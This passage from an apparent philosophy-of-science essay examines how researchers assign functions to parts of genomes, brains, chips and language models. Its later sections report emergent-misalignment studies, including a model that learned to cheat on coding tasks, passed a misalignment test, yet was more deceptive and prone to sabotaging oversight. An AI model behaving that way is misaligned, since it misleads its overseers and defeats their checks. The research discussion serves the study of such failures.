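| Survival in the natural habitat | Function, unless by-products are excluded | None, unless someone would select it | Function if it helps on usual inputs | Deployment distribution |
| Biological goals | Unclear | None | Function if the answers help people | Purposes of designers and users |
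| Typical contribution | None | None | Function if it usually helps | Deployment distribution |
| Causal history | None | None, unless someone kept it | Function if its effect on the loss shaped it | Training objective or designer's purpose |
| Stated goal | Relative to diagnosis | Relative to flow control | Relative to the answers | Whatever the researcher states |

Whether a component has a function can depend on whether it is judged by the training objective, the designer's purpose or the deployment distribution. Suppose many web pages repeat a popular mistake, and one neuron makes a model more likely to repeat it. The neuron lowers the next-token loss on web text, so it has a function relative to the training objective. But if the developers want true answers, the neuron works against their purpose. If hardly anyone asks the model about the subject, the neuron makes almost no difference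 on the deployment distribution. Developers also train many models in several phases with different objectives, so more than one objective may have shaped a neuron's weights.

Even a single agreed goal excludes less in a network than in an animal. The heart's thump comes with the pumping, so evolution had no need to adjust it. Training adjusts nearly every weight in a network to lower the same loss, so most components probably lower it at least a little, and the size of their contribution becomes important. Bigelow and Pargetter leave open whether a trait must raise the chance of survival above some threshold or only raise it significantly, and that detail could decide most cases in a network. Tigges and colleagues could remove most of a Qwen model's neuron activations with only a small rise in loss. A great many of those activations may have a function if any contribution to lower loss is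 enough, but very few will if the contribution has to be large.

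## How did genomics and neuroscience handle the same objection?

Geneticists have already argued publicly about how little something may do and still have a function. The dispute concerned the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), an international project that began in 2003, with money from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, to list everything functional in human DNA. In September 2012 the project announced that about 80% of the genome has a "biochemical function". The press widely reported that ENCODE had disproved the existence of large amounts of junk DNA, meaning DNA that does nothing for the organism carrying it. Critics replied that having an effect is not the same as having a function, as philosophers had argued against Cummins. Neuroscientists run into the same problem whenever they damage part of a brain and see what stops working.

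### The 80% figure

According to National Geographic's *ENCODE*, 442 scientists carried out 24 types of experiment on 147 types of cell. The experiments mapped where cells copy DNA into RNA, where proteins that control genes attach to DNA, how cells pack it and which chemical marks the packing proteins carry. As *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* explains, a region counted as functional if it appeared on any of these maps. *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders* summarises the finding as most of the genome taking part in at least one such event in at least one type of cell. If $R_{c,e}$ is the DNA that experiment $e$ picks out in cell type $c$, the functional part of the genome was

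$$F=\bigcup_{c}\bigcup_{e}R_{c,e}.$$

Adding an experiment or a cell type can enlarge $F$ but never shrink it, so the figure depends partly on how widely the scientists searched. Similarly, almost every component of a network will affect some logit if a researcher tries enough inputs.

The evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and several colleagues, who count only selected effects as functions, attacked the claim in 2013. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, which Graur wrote with two co-authors, argues that if every activity is a function, then when a car hits a pedestrian, the hood has the function of harming the pedestrian and the pedestrian has the function of denting the hood. The example works better against ENCODE's criterion than against Cummins's account, on which denting the hood is a function only if it helps to explain some system's capacity.

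Evidence of selection gives a much lower figure. *Mutational Load* reports estimates that purifying selection, which weeds out harmful mutations, acts on 3–15% of the human genome. If 80% is functional, then at least 65% of the genome has functions that mutations hardly ever damage badly enough to be selected against. Graur and colleagues considered this kind of conclusion absurd.

The biochemist W. Ford Doolittle also criticised ENCODE in 2013. Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, say that the case against junk DNA confuses different meanings of "function". They cite recent estimates that perhaps 90% of our DNA is biochemically active but makes no contribution to fitness that depends on its sequence, and possibly none at all. They also compare our genome with those of other vertebrates. A lungfish's genome is about 60 times the size of ours, so if the same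 share were functional, a lungfish would have about 60 times as much functional DNA. Doolittle told Gitschier, in *The Philosophical Approach*, that much of genomics wrongly treats organisms as "finely honed machines". A cell may copy a stretch of DNA into RNA only because its copying machinery is imprecise. *Genomic indicators of gene function* therefore describes junk as a null hypothesis, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a function.

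Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defended ENCODE by questioning the evidence from selection. To tell whether selection has preserved a sequence, biologists compare it with DNA that they assume has no function, often the remains of transposons, which are sequences that copied themselves around the genome long ago. If some of those remains have functions, estimates of how much of the genome selection has preserved may be too low. Mattick and Dinger also appeal to how precisely the activity of DNA varies from one tissue to another. This precision is better evidence of function than activity alone, because noise should be less orderly. But side effects can be orderly too, such as the regular sound of a beating heart.

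The philosophers Pierre-Luc Germain, Emanuele Ratti and Federico Boem defended ENCODE in 2014 by appealing to causal roles. On their reading, ENCODE claimed that 80% of the genome is active in ways that very probably matter to something medical researchers want to explain. Selection may be a poor guide to what matters in medicine, because DNA that contributes to a disease of old age may make little difference to how many children people have. This is a fair point, but for most of the 80% nobody had the adequate analysis that Cummins requires, so the figure was unproven even by his standard. Biologists could use ENCODE's maps to decide where to look, much as researchers use an automated circuit search on a neural network.

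ENCODE's later publications are more careful. In *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, Abascal, Acosta and colleagues (2020) count biochemical activities as functional if they have "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". *Perspectives on ENCODE* (2020) describes nearly a million human regions as candidates that "may serve functional roles" in regulating genes. This wording specifies the target capacity, gene regulation, and treats a biochemical signal as a reason to investigate.

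Other researchers combine several kinds of evidence. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* uses 22 annotations, including conservation and biochemical signals, to estimate the probability that each position is functional. With a cut-off of 0.5, the method classes 33.3% of the genome as functional, though this share depends on the cut-off.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

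Neuroscientists can't easily check whether their methods find real functions, because nobody knows what most parts of the brain do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on a chip that engineers understand thoroughly, the processor of an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring, which made it possible to simulate all 3,510 of its transistors.

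Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then started each game and checked whether the system drew the first image. The damage stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, one game for 186 and none for 1,565. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Somebody who knew nothing about computers might conclude that a few of the 186 are specifically for running Donkey Kong.

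Jonas and Kording call this sort of finding "grossly misleading". Transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, which any program may use. Suppose one transistor helps to carry digits in addition, and when it is stuck on, only Donkey Kong gets a sum wrong while starting up. Then only Donkey Kong will fail. The effect is real, and anyone with the simulator can reproduce it, but it reflects which sums the three games happen to do first.

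In Cummins's terms, the experiment identifies a part, the transistor, and a capacity to be explained, drawing Donkey Kong's first image, but it doesn't show what the part does. Saying that the transistor "makes Donkey Kong run" would be trivial. A proper analysis would start from the game's instructions, explain how the chip decodes them and sends numbers to the adder, and show that the transistor carries a digit in that process. Relative to that analysis, the transistor does have a function in running Donkey Kong, and it could have the same function in running a payroll program. Defining function by the designer's purpose leads to the same conclusion here, since the chip went on sale in 1975, six years before the game.

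The label also depends on which other games the researchers tried. If $N_{\text{DK}}$, $N_{\text{SI}}$ and $N_{\text{P}}$ are the sets of transistors whose damage stops each game, the supposed Donkey Kong transistors are

$$D=N_{\text{DK}}\setminus(N_{\text{SI}}\cup N_{\text{P}}).$$

Jonas and Kording also had a copy of Asteroids, but they tested only the three games that reliably produced images. Testing a fourth game could remove transistors from $D$, the list of Donkey Kong transistors, but never add any. By contrast, more experiments could only increase the share of the genome that ENCODE counted as functional.

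The test covered only the start of each game, so it would miss a transistor that matters only later. It therefore also didn't show that the 1,565 transistors whose damage stopped none of the games were useless.

Damage is more informative when the damaged part roughly matches a capacity. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers after hammer blows and finds that those with faulty displays all have damage to the video card. She learns little about how a computer works, but she is right that the display depends on the card. Jonas and Kording similarly allow that disabling a whole graphics chip might roughly locate a function. They think disabling single transistors would be more informative if researchers could control exactly which instructions the processor was carrying out, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic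 operation. Knowing beforehand that processors contain adders would also help, because researchers could then search for them.

### Testing rival functions

*Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace 2025) compares the ways neuroscientists find out what a part contributes as well as whether it matters. Mace's examples concern the dentate gyrus, part of a brain region called the hippocampus. Researchers often rely on what others have concluded. For example, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory tagged cells in the dentate gyrus that were active while mice explored one place. The researchers then used light to switch those cells on while the mice learned to fear a different place. When the mice went back to the first place, they froze, although nothing bad had happened to them there. The researchers concluded that the cells store a memory of the first place, partly because earlier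 work had located memories in the dentate gyrus.

Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result. The cells might store the whole memory or only part of it, or they might act as an index to a memory in the cortex. They might keep similar memories apart or complete a memory from a fragment. Or they might just help another structure do one of these things.

Mace thinks neuroscientists do better with "subtractive analysis", which means setting up comparisons that can distinguish rival functions. Some researchers look for differences between parts. Xiaochen Sun and colleagues, for example, used genetic markers to separate two groups of cells in the dentate gyrus, and found evidence that one helps mice generalise from a memory and the other helps them discriminate. Others vary the task. Brian Bernier and colleagues asked whether the dentate gyrus helps mice to form a fearful memory or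 to recall it. Silencing it during training showed that mice need it to form the memory. They could still recall the memory when it was silenced afterwards, which seemed to rule out a role in recall.

Bernier and colleagues then introduced a harmless place that resembled the one where the mice had received shocks. Mice with a silenced dentate gyrus froze more than normal mice in the harmless place if they had not visited it before training. If they had visited it, they froze less than normal mice in the place where they had received shocks. Both groups apparently confused the two places, so the dentate gyrus does seem to help recall by telling similar places apart.

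This kind of experiment tests a claim about what the part does. It would also test whether the "Donkey Kong transistor" is specific to that game. If the transistor's function is to carry digits, disabling it should also break a different program that does the same sums, whereas disabling a transistor that served only Donkey Kong would not affect that program.

Researchers still have to choose which rival functions to consider. Mace says that they limit the list somewhat arbitrarily, based on their interests, earlier work and current controversies, and that subtractive analysis may be only a useful rule of thumb. Mace is undecided about whether current function claims in neuroscience are warranted, but leans towards optimism. An arbitrary list doesn't make the result arbitrary, however. Bernier and colleagues chose to ask about forming and recalling memories, but the mice could have behaved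 in a way that counted against either answer. The greater danger is that researchers leave the right function off the list.

Mace also notes that neuroscientists can't hold the rest of a circuit fixed while they change one part. Interpretability researchers can, but they need good candidates just as much. Mace mainly advises varying the standard experiments more, because simple tasks are easy to repeat in other laboratories, but researchers often can't use them to tell one function from another.

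### What neurons represent

Many philosophers agree that to represent something is to have the function of tracking it. Philosophers who try to explain what neurons represent have mostly relied on evolution or learning. Hacohen (2022) argues in *What Are Neural Representations?* that Cummins's account of function would suit the way neuroscientists use the term "representation", but takes no position on other function claims. On Hacohen's version, a neural component $x$ represents $X$ relative to an explanation if $x$ can track $X$ and the explanation adequately accounts for something the brain can do, partly by citing $x$'s ability to track $X$.

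Hacohen's example is the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady while the head turns. Nerve fibres from the inner ear fire at a rate that varies with the head's velocity, and the brain uses this signal to move the eyes in compensation. Relative to this explanation, the fibres represent head velocity. But their firing rate also tracks the velocity of the fluid in the ear's canals, and the reflex depends on that as well, so choosing the reflex as the target capacity doesn't determine which velocity the fibres represent. Hacohen answers that the explanation determines this, because it cites the head's velocity and not the fluid's.

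One could presumably give an equally correct explanation that does cite the fluid, and relative to that explanation the fibres would represent the fluid's velocity. Hacohen accepts that what neurons represent can depend on the explanation in this way. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex are sensitive to both orientation and contrast, and Hacohen thinks it is right to say that they represent different things in explanations of different abilities.

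Garson objects that a view like this makes functions depend on what people want. He would like retractable claws, but lacking them doesn't mean his hands are malfunctioning. Hacohen replies that producing claws would be a function of hands only if an adequate explanation of a human capacity cited their ability to do so, and there is no such explanation. Real malfunctions are still possible because Hacohen, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, assigns functions to types of part. If one person's fibres don't track head velocity, they fail to do what fibres of that type do in the explanation.

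Neander worries instead that if functions depend on researchers' aims, they can't also explain how people come to have aims. Hacohen grants this, but is trying only to describe how neuroscientists use the word "representation", not to explain how thought is possible.

A more serious weakness is that Hacohen doesn't define an adequate explanation or require it to be a functional analysis. The account therefore loses Cummins's three measures of explanatory interest and depends heavily on neuroscientists' judgement about which explanations succeed. Hacohen claims only that the approach is viable and still has to be compared with its rivals.

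Hacohen's account does exclude some tempting claims. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose switching varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, though they knew that none of the five they displayed was directly related to brightness. If those had been neurons, a neuroscientist might well have said that they represent brightness, but on Hacohen's account the transistors don't, because the engineers explain the chip without appealing to that correlation.

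## Which capacity do interpretability researchers choose?

Engineers built the Atari processor to run any program, so starting Donkey Kong was an odd capacity to choose. It is harder to say what a language model is for. Developers first train it to predict text, people use it for particular tasks, and safety researchers want to know that it won't do certain harmful things. Interpretability researchers have taken each of these as the target capacity, and one component can have different functions, or none, depending on which they choose.

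### Predicting text in general

The broadest choice is everything the model does when it predicts text. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made this choice in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, where they studied a small model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split the model's weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces, which add up to the original weights apart from a small remainder. They also trained a second network to estimate, at each position in a text, which pieces they could remove without changing the model's output. Only about 10,000 pieces ever mattered, and an average position needed 205 of them.

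The main attraction of this kind of study is that researchers don't have to invent a task. The network's developers have already chosen the objective and the text, which in this case is part of a public collection called the Pile. The choice of text still affects the result, since different parts of the network would presumably matter if the collection had more computer code.

Even "predicting text" covers two capacities, predicting as the original model does and predicting well. Bushnaq and colleagues mainly trained their method to keep the KL divergence from the original model's predictions small. On that measure, a component needed for one of the model's usual mistakes counts as much as one needed for a correct prediction. Next-token loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token, so a component could be important for keeping the KL divergence small without helping to lower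 this loss.

An average over all text also makes large differences look small. The original model had a loss of 2.71. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that their method rated as important, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff they used. A loss of 3.02 is no better than the original model achieved after 8% of its training. To explain how the model does anything in particular, they also had to study narrower behaviours, such as closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her".

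A model can even get worse at a task while its loss improves. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia 160M, an open model with saved copies from many stages of training, on the IOI task of completing a sentence with the right name. Its loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, but at step 2,000 the model favoured the right name over the wrong one in only 31.7% of sentences, when guessing would give 50%. This was not an accident of one run, since the lowest accuracy averaged 27.7% in nine other training runs.

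Dahiya and Blondin found that 21 of the step-2,000 model's 144 attention heads made it worse at the task. They replaced the output of some of these heads on a given prompt with an average, which raised the logit difference by 0.80. The heads were copying the name that occurs twice, which in IOI is always the wrong one. In ordinary text, a name that has just appeared twice is often a good guess, so the same heads may well have been useful there. Anyone who looked only at the loss would not have known that the model had a problem with names.

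### Performing one task

Researchers define a specific capacity to study by choosing prompts, deciding what counts as a right answer and scoring the model on them. Sharkey and colleagues complain of "streetlight interpretability", meaning that researchers have picked tasks because they are simple to define and study. Success on those tasks is weak evidence of how hard it would be to explain an arbitrary one. They also point out that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task but poorly match its behaviour on individual prompts.

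Researchers can also give two capacities the same name. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without a change to its weights. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two ways of measuring it in 12 models. One is accuracy on a task after ten worked examples, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings. The other is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of an ordinary text than at the 50th, which indicates how much the model gains from a longer context.

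The two measures pick out different heads. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Function vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, which researchers can add to the network so that it does the task without useful examples. Some heads do a little of both, so Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest heads of one kind while sparing the strongest of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy on the tasks about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads lowered it considerably. On the measure based on ordinary text, removing induction heads generally had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

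Earlier researchers had called induction heads the main mechanism of in-context learning, based largely on the loss at different token positions. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that much of the disagreement comes from measuring in-context learning differently. Both sides can be right about what the heads do, because they were explaining different capacities.

A task score doesn't measure what a component does outside the task. Researchers who search only for components that raise the score will also miss those that lower it, and if they do find them, they can't tell from the task why the network has them. This happened with the "negative" heads of GPT-2 Small.

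### One head under two capacities

The researchers who found the IOI circuit classed head L10H7 as negative because it lowers the score of the right name, though not by enough to change the model's answer. McDougall and colleagues instead studied the head on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They replaced the head's output with its average and looked for the places where this raised the loss most. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's benefit. In 80% of a sample from these, the head was suppressing a copy of an earlier word. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", it lowers the score of a second "Adobe" and so makes "passwords" more likely.

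They found the same pattern in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes the head lower that token's logit more than almost any other. In a simplified test of the head's attention, a prediction of a token led the head to attend to that same token 95.7% of the time.

The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains comes from comparing two ablations. Let $\overline D_{\text{all}}$ be the average KL divergence from the normal predictions when the head's direct effect on the output is gone, and $\overline D_{\text{rest}}$ the divergence when only copy suppression remains. The share explained is

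$$1-\frac{\overline D_{\text{rest}}}{\overline D_{\text{all}}}=76.9\%.$$

This measures how much the head changes the predictions, whether it improves or worsens them. When McDougall and colleagues used loss instead, copy suppression explained 82% of the head's net benefit, but only 45% of the changes in loss when they counted gains and harms alike. The head worsens the model's predictions in almost as many places as it improves them, so it helps predict text only on average. The same is true of other heads. Most heads in the last three layers do direct harm in more than a quarter of places, so if a component had to help everywhere to have a function, hardly any of them would have one.

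The test behind the 76.9% figure also seems lenient, because the same procedure explained over half of the effect of many other heads, including ones that nobody thinks suppress copying. When the researchers computed the head's attention only from the words that the model was about to predict, they recovered 25% of its effect, or 61% after several adjustments. Copy suppression seems to be the head's main job on ordinary text, but the exact share of the effect it explains depends on how strictly one defines copy suppression.

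A little arithmetic shows why the same operation helps on web text and hurts on IOI. Suppose the model gives a probability $q$ to a word that has already appeared, and in contexts of this kind the word really does come next a fraction $r$ of the time. If we score only whether the word comes next, the average loss is

$$\ell(q)=-r\log q-(1-r)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q=r$. If earlier heads push $q$ up to 0.9 when $r$ is only 0.6, lowering $q$ to 0.6 reduces the loss from 0.98 to 0.67. But in an IOI sentence the right name has always appeared already, so for that name $r$ is 1. Lowering $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6 then raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.51. The people who designed the task made copying the right name correct every time, so a head that guards against too much copying can only do harm.

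With Cummins's definition, one can then give the head at least four different roles:

| Target capacity | What L10H7 does | Its function |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text | Lowers the average loss | To suppress over-confident copying |
| Picking the right name in IOI | Lowers the right name's score | None |
| Picking the right name by a margin of about 3.56 | Keeps the margin from being larger | To limit the margin |
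| Picking the right name after damage to the name movers | Suppresses less, because they copy less | To help make up for the damage |

The head has no function in the second row because the procedure that explains the right answers (list the names, discard the repeated one, output the other) has no step for it to perform. The label "negative name mover" describes its effect on a score. An explanation of why the score is not higher has to mention the head, so it has the function in the third row. These two capacities sound almost the same, and IOI researchers usually measure the first by the margin.

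McDougall and colleagues give a reason to prefer the description they found on web text. In repeated sequences of random tokens, L10H7 lowers the score of the token that would continue the repetition more than any other head in the model does. They conclude that a component can seem to follow a procedure specific to one task while doing something more general. This shows that "negative name mover" is too narrow a description of what the head does, but it doesn't show that predicting web text is the right capacity to explain.

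The head's benefit on web text also doesn't show why training produced it. McDougall and colleagues offer three guesses. The head may have formed to curb over-confidence, to undo crude copying by earlier heads, or to offset a side effect of GPT-2's use of one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens. Removing the head's direct effect turns the model from slightly over-confident to slightly under-confident, which fits the first guess. But they warn that this may be incidental, and that the way a head lowers the loss now may not be the reason it formed.

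Similar heads in other models have other roles. In the fully trained Pythia 160M, the most important suppressing head attends to the name that occurs twice and lowers that name's score, so it helps with IOI. Dahiya and Blondin found that replacing the head's output reduced the logit difference of 3.79 by 2.66. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes copy suppression in a small model that sorts lists. The suppressing head in that model works in parallel with the copying head and cannot respond to its output, so it is hard to regard as correcting the copying head's mistakes. It seems to make small adjustments to the sorting instead.

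### After training on rewards

The case for treating next-token prediction as the overall capacity is strongest for a model like GPT-2, which had no other training. The models that most people use have had more. As Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe it, developers first train a model to predict text and then teach it to play one character, a helpful assistant. Part of the later training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. A common objective is

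$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y$ is its answer to a prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward. The second term penalises the model for moving too far from $\pi_0$, the model as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The formula doesn't include loss on web text, although the penalty preserves some of what the model learned from that text.

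One could say that the model still predicts text, but text by a different author. Lu and colleagues write that the result is a model "adept at predicting what this Assistant character might say". But web pages exist independently of the model, so anyone can check a prediction against the word that came next, whereas the only such record of what the Assistant would say is the sample conversations that developers supply. Beyond those samples, the reward largely determines what the Assistant would say, so a good prediction is hard to distinguish from a well-rewarded answer.

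Earning reward is the other obvious candidate for an overall capacity. Choosing it could change a component's function even if training did not change the component. For example, a head that makes the model less confident without changing its answer might lower the loss on web text, but it contributes nothing to earning reward if the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right.

But reward leaves out what the model does on prompts that weren't part of this training, which can be the most important result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance, or insecure computer code. (The lead author is not the Wang of the IOI study.) Many of the resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, although nobody had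 rewarded such answers. A complete explanation of how such a model earns its reward could therefore omit these malicious answers.

Researchers can also avoid the question by explaining why the model gives its outputs, regardless of what those outputs are good for, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with their main measure. This works for any model, but someone still has to choose the inputs. Cummins's account doesn't require an overall capacity anyway, since an analyst can explain the model's arithmetic and its politeness separately. The question matters more for people who think a part's function depends on the goal of the whole system or on what training selected, because they have to say which objective counts.

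### Is safety something a model can do?

Many safety properties are absences. A developer may want a model never to encourage violence, for instance, whatever anyone types. Researchers usually test for this with a set of prompts and a grader, which is often another language model. If the grader gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a badness score $g(x,y)$, and scores above $\tau$ count as failures, the failure rate is

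$$M=\Pr_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[g(x,y)>\tau\big].$$

The researchers choose the distribution of prompts $D$, the grader and the threshold. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. An answer in which the model expressed a desire for more power did not count unless it was also malicious or illegal. Another laboratory could reasonably make different choices, but it would then be studying a slightly different property.

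Not doing something can be a capacity in Cummins's sense. The contractile vacuole helps explain why a protozoan doesn't burst, because the water that seeps in would otherwise burst it. A calculator never threatens anyone, but no part of it has the function of preventing threats, because nothing in it would produce one. The same applies to a language model too weak to write a coherent threat. To claim that a component keeps a model safe, researchers therefore need evidence that something else in the model would otherwise produce the harmful behaviour.

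The open-ended range of inputs is a harder problem. A capacity like dissolving in water has fairly clear conditions, and we can predict from a few tests what the next grain of salt will do. "Never gives malicious answers" covers every prompt that anyone might write. Suppose we draw 44 prompts at random from those that people use, and a model answers each one once. If its true failure rate is 6.6%, it still has a 5% chance of giving only harmless answers, since $(1-0.066)^{44}\approx0.05$. Real test prompts aren't random draws, and an unusual prompt may matter more than thousands of ordinary ones.

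Wang and colleagues found a failure of this kind. A model that had learned to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test, yet other tests showed that it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight. If the target capacity was giving acceptable answers to the main test's prompts, the model had it completely, even though it lacked the property that people care about.

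Small changes to a prompt can also change how harmful a model's answers are. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight questions and put them to models that they had deliberately made misaligned. They made 200 versions and scored the answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Depending on the model, the average score varied by 52 to 74 points between versions of the same question. The random tokens hardly affect what the question means, so it is unclear which score describes the model's disposition to answer it.

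The automatic grader also adds uncertainty. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, their scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the grader's. Two other language models agreed with the grader about equally well, and the researchers took this as evidence that it was reliable. That seems fair for comparing averages over hundreds of answers, but this level of correlation leaves a lot of disagreement about individual ones.

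Researchers have mostly explained how misbehaviour arises rather than why it is absent. This is a sensible substitute, because misbehaviour is something a model does, and researchers can trace what produces it. But explaining one kind of misbehaviour doesn't show that the model is free of others. Sharkey and colleagues note that monitoring for one behaviour may require understanding a model on only a narrow range of inputs, whereas formal verification might require understanding it on the whole range.

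### Directions for character traits

Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on other subjects. For example, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Several groups explain such cases by directions in the network's activations that correspond to kinds of character.

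The simplest method produces a persona vector. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers describe a trait in ordinary words, collect two contrasting groups of activations, and subtract one group's average from the other's. They can then strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of this vector to the activations, or weaken it by subtracting one. They call both steering.

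Lu and colleagues did something similar with whole characters in three models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations as it answered 240 questions in different versions of each role. They call the direction from the average role to the model's ordinary manner the Assistant Axis. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to take on other identities. For one of the three, they could also run the same answers through the version that had only learned to predict text. The main directions of difference between roles were nearly identical in the two versions.

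These directions therefore probably had a use before anyone trained the model to be an assistant. Keeping track of what kind of person is speaking helps a model predict a story or an interview. The function of such a direction may be to track the speaker when the capacity being explained is predicting text, and to keep the model in one role when the capacity is being a reliable assistant.

Wang and colleagues searched for directions without choosing the traits beforehand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Of the 2.1 million features in their dictionary for GPT-4o, they tested the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations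 from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

They suggest that the model learned about such characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice amplifies them because a malicious character is likely to give bad advice. The character then gives bad answers on other subjects too. If this is right, the toxic persona feature has at least three functions. It helps the model predict what villains say, helps the retrained model give the wrong advice in its new training data, and contributes to malicious answers elsewhere. A safety researcher would want to suppress the feature, but a novelist using the model to write villains might want to keep it.

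In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and made misaligned models behave almost normally again. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the idea that the features come from the original training text.

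Misalignment is less clearly a single capacity with one explanation. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce more factual errors. Li and colleagues tested whether a direction from one misaligned model works in another. After they trained Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it from 4.48% to 15.28%.

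The code direction was nearly at right angles to the medical one (cosine similarity −0.04), while the medical and financial directions had a similarity of 0.77. Wang and colleagues also found that their model trained on insecure code behaved least like the others. "Being misaligned" may therefore be too broad a target capacity, much as "being ill" would be for a physiologist. A direction that has a function in producing one kind of misalignment may not have the same function in producing another.

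Li and colleagues go further and deny that emergent misalignment amounts to taking on a general evil persona. They found that the retrained models' answers were more harmful the more a prompt resembled the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between harmfulness and distance from those data. For models that were only told to be evil, the average was −0.08. But the correlations behind that second average ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across the four models, and in Olmo the instruction produced as strong a trend as the training did. A persona could also be more active on prompts that resemble the training data. The result is stronger evidence against a complete and uniform change of character than against persona features being part of the explanation.

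On Cummins's account, a persona feature needs more than an effect on a grader's score to have a function. Explaining malicious answers by a malicious-character feature is close to explaining a throbbing sound by a part that throbs, though it also accounts for the spread of bad answers from car maintenance to bank robbery and gives a source for the feature. It doesn't identify which parts of the network read the feature or how they turn it into particular answers. Wang and colleagues say this may require circuit-level study.

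A feature can also be active because the model recognises bad behaviour, not because it is about to behave badly. Sharkey and colleagues think that a monitor could be useful even if it can't distinguish these cases. The toxic persona feature may already be useful as a warning sign, since its activity rose in models trained on only 5% bad examples, while their misalignment score was still zero. To say what the feature's function is in those models, researchers would also need to identify something the models do that its activity helps to explain.

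## How do the score and the corrupted prompt change which parts count?

An experiment on how a model picks the right name needs a metric to score the output and, for activation patching, a corrupted prompt to compare with the original. Changing either can change which capacity the experiment is about.

### Three ways to score an answer

Suppose the right answer is token $r$, with logit $z_r$, and a particular wrong answer is $r'$. Researchers mostly use one of three metrics. The logit difference compares the two answers:

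$$\mathrm{LD}=z_r-z_{r'}.$$

The probability of the right answer, $P(r)$, comes from the softmax, so it depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary.

The KL divergence doesn't single out any answer. It measures how far the model's predictions $P$ after a patch are from its predictions $P_{\text{clean}}$ on the original prompt, over every token $v$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P)=\sum_v P_{\text{clean}}(v)\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(v)}{P(v)}.$$

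These metrics can disagree about the same component. Suppose that in an IOI sentence the logit of "Mary" is 3, the logit of "John" is 1, and all the other tokens together have a weight of $e^3$ in the softmax. The logit difference is 2, and

$$P(\text{Mary})=\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^1+e^3}\approx 0.47.$$

Now add a component that raises the logits of both names by 2. The logit difference is still 2, but

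$$P(\text{Mary})=\frac{e^5}{e^5+e^3+e^3}\approx 0.79.$$

The component has no effect on the logit difference but a large effect on probability. It also counts by KL divergence, which is about 0.31 between the predictions with the component and those without it.

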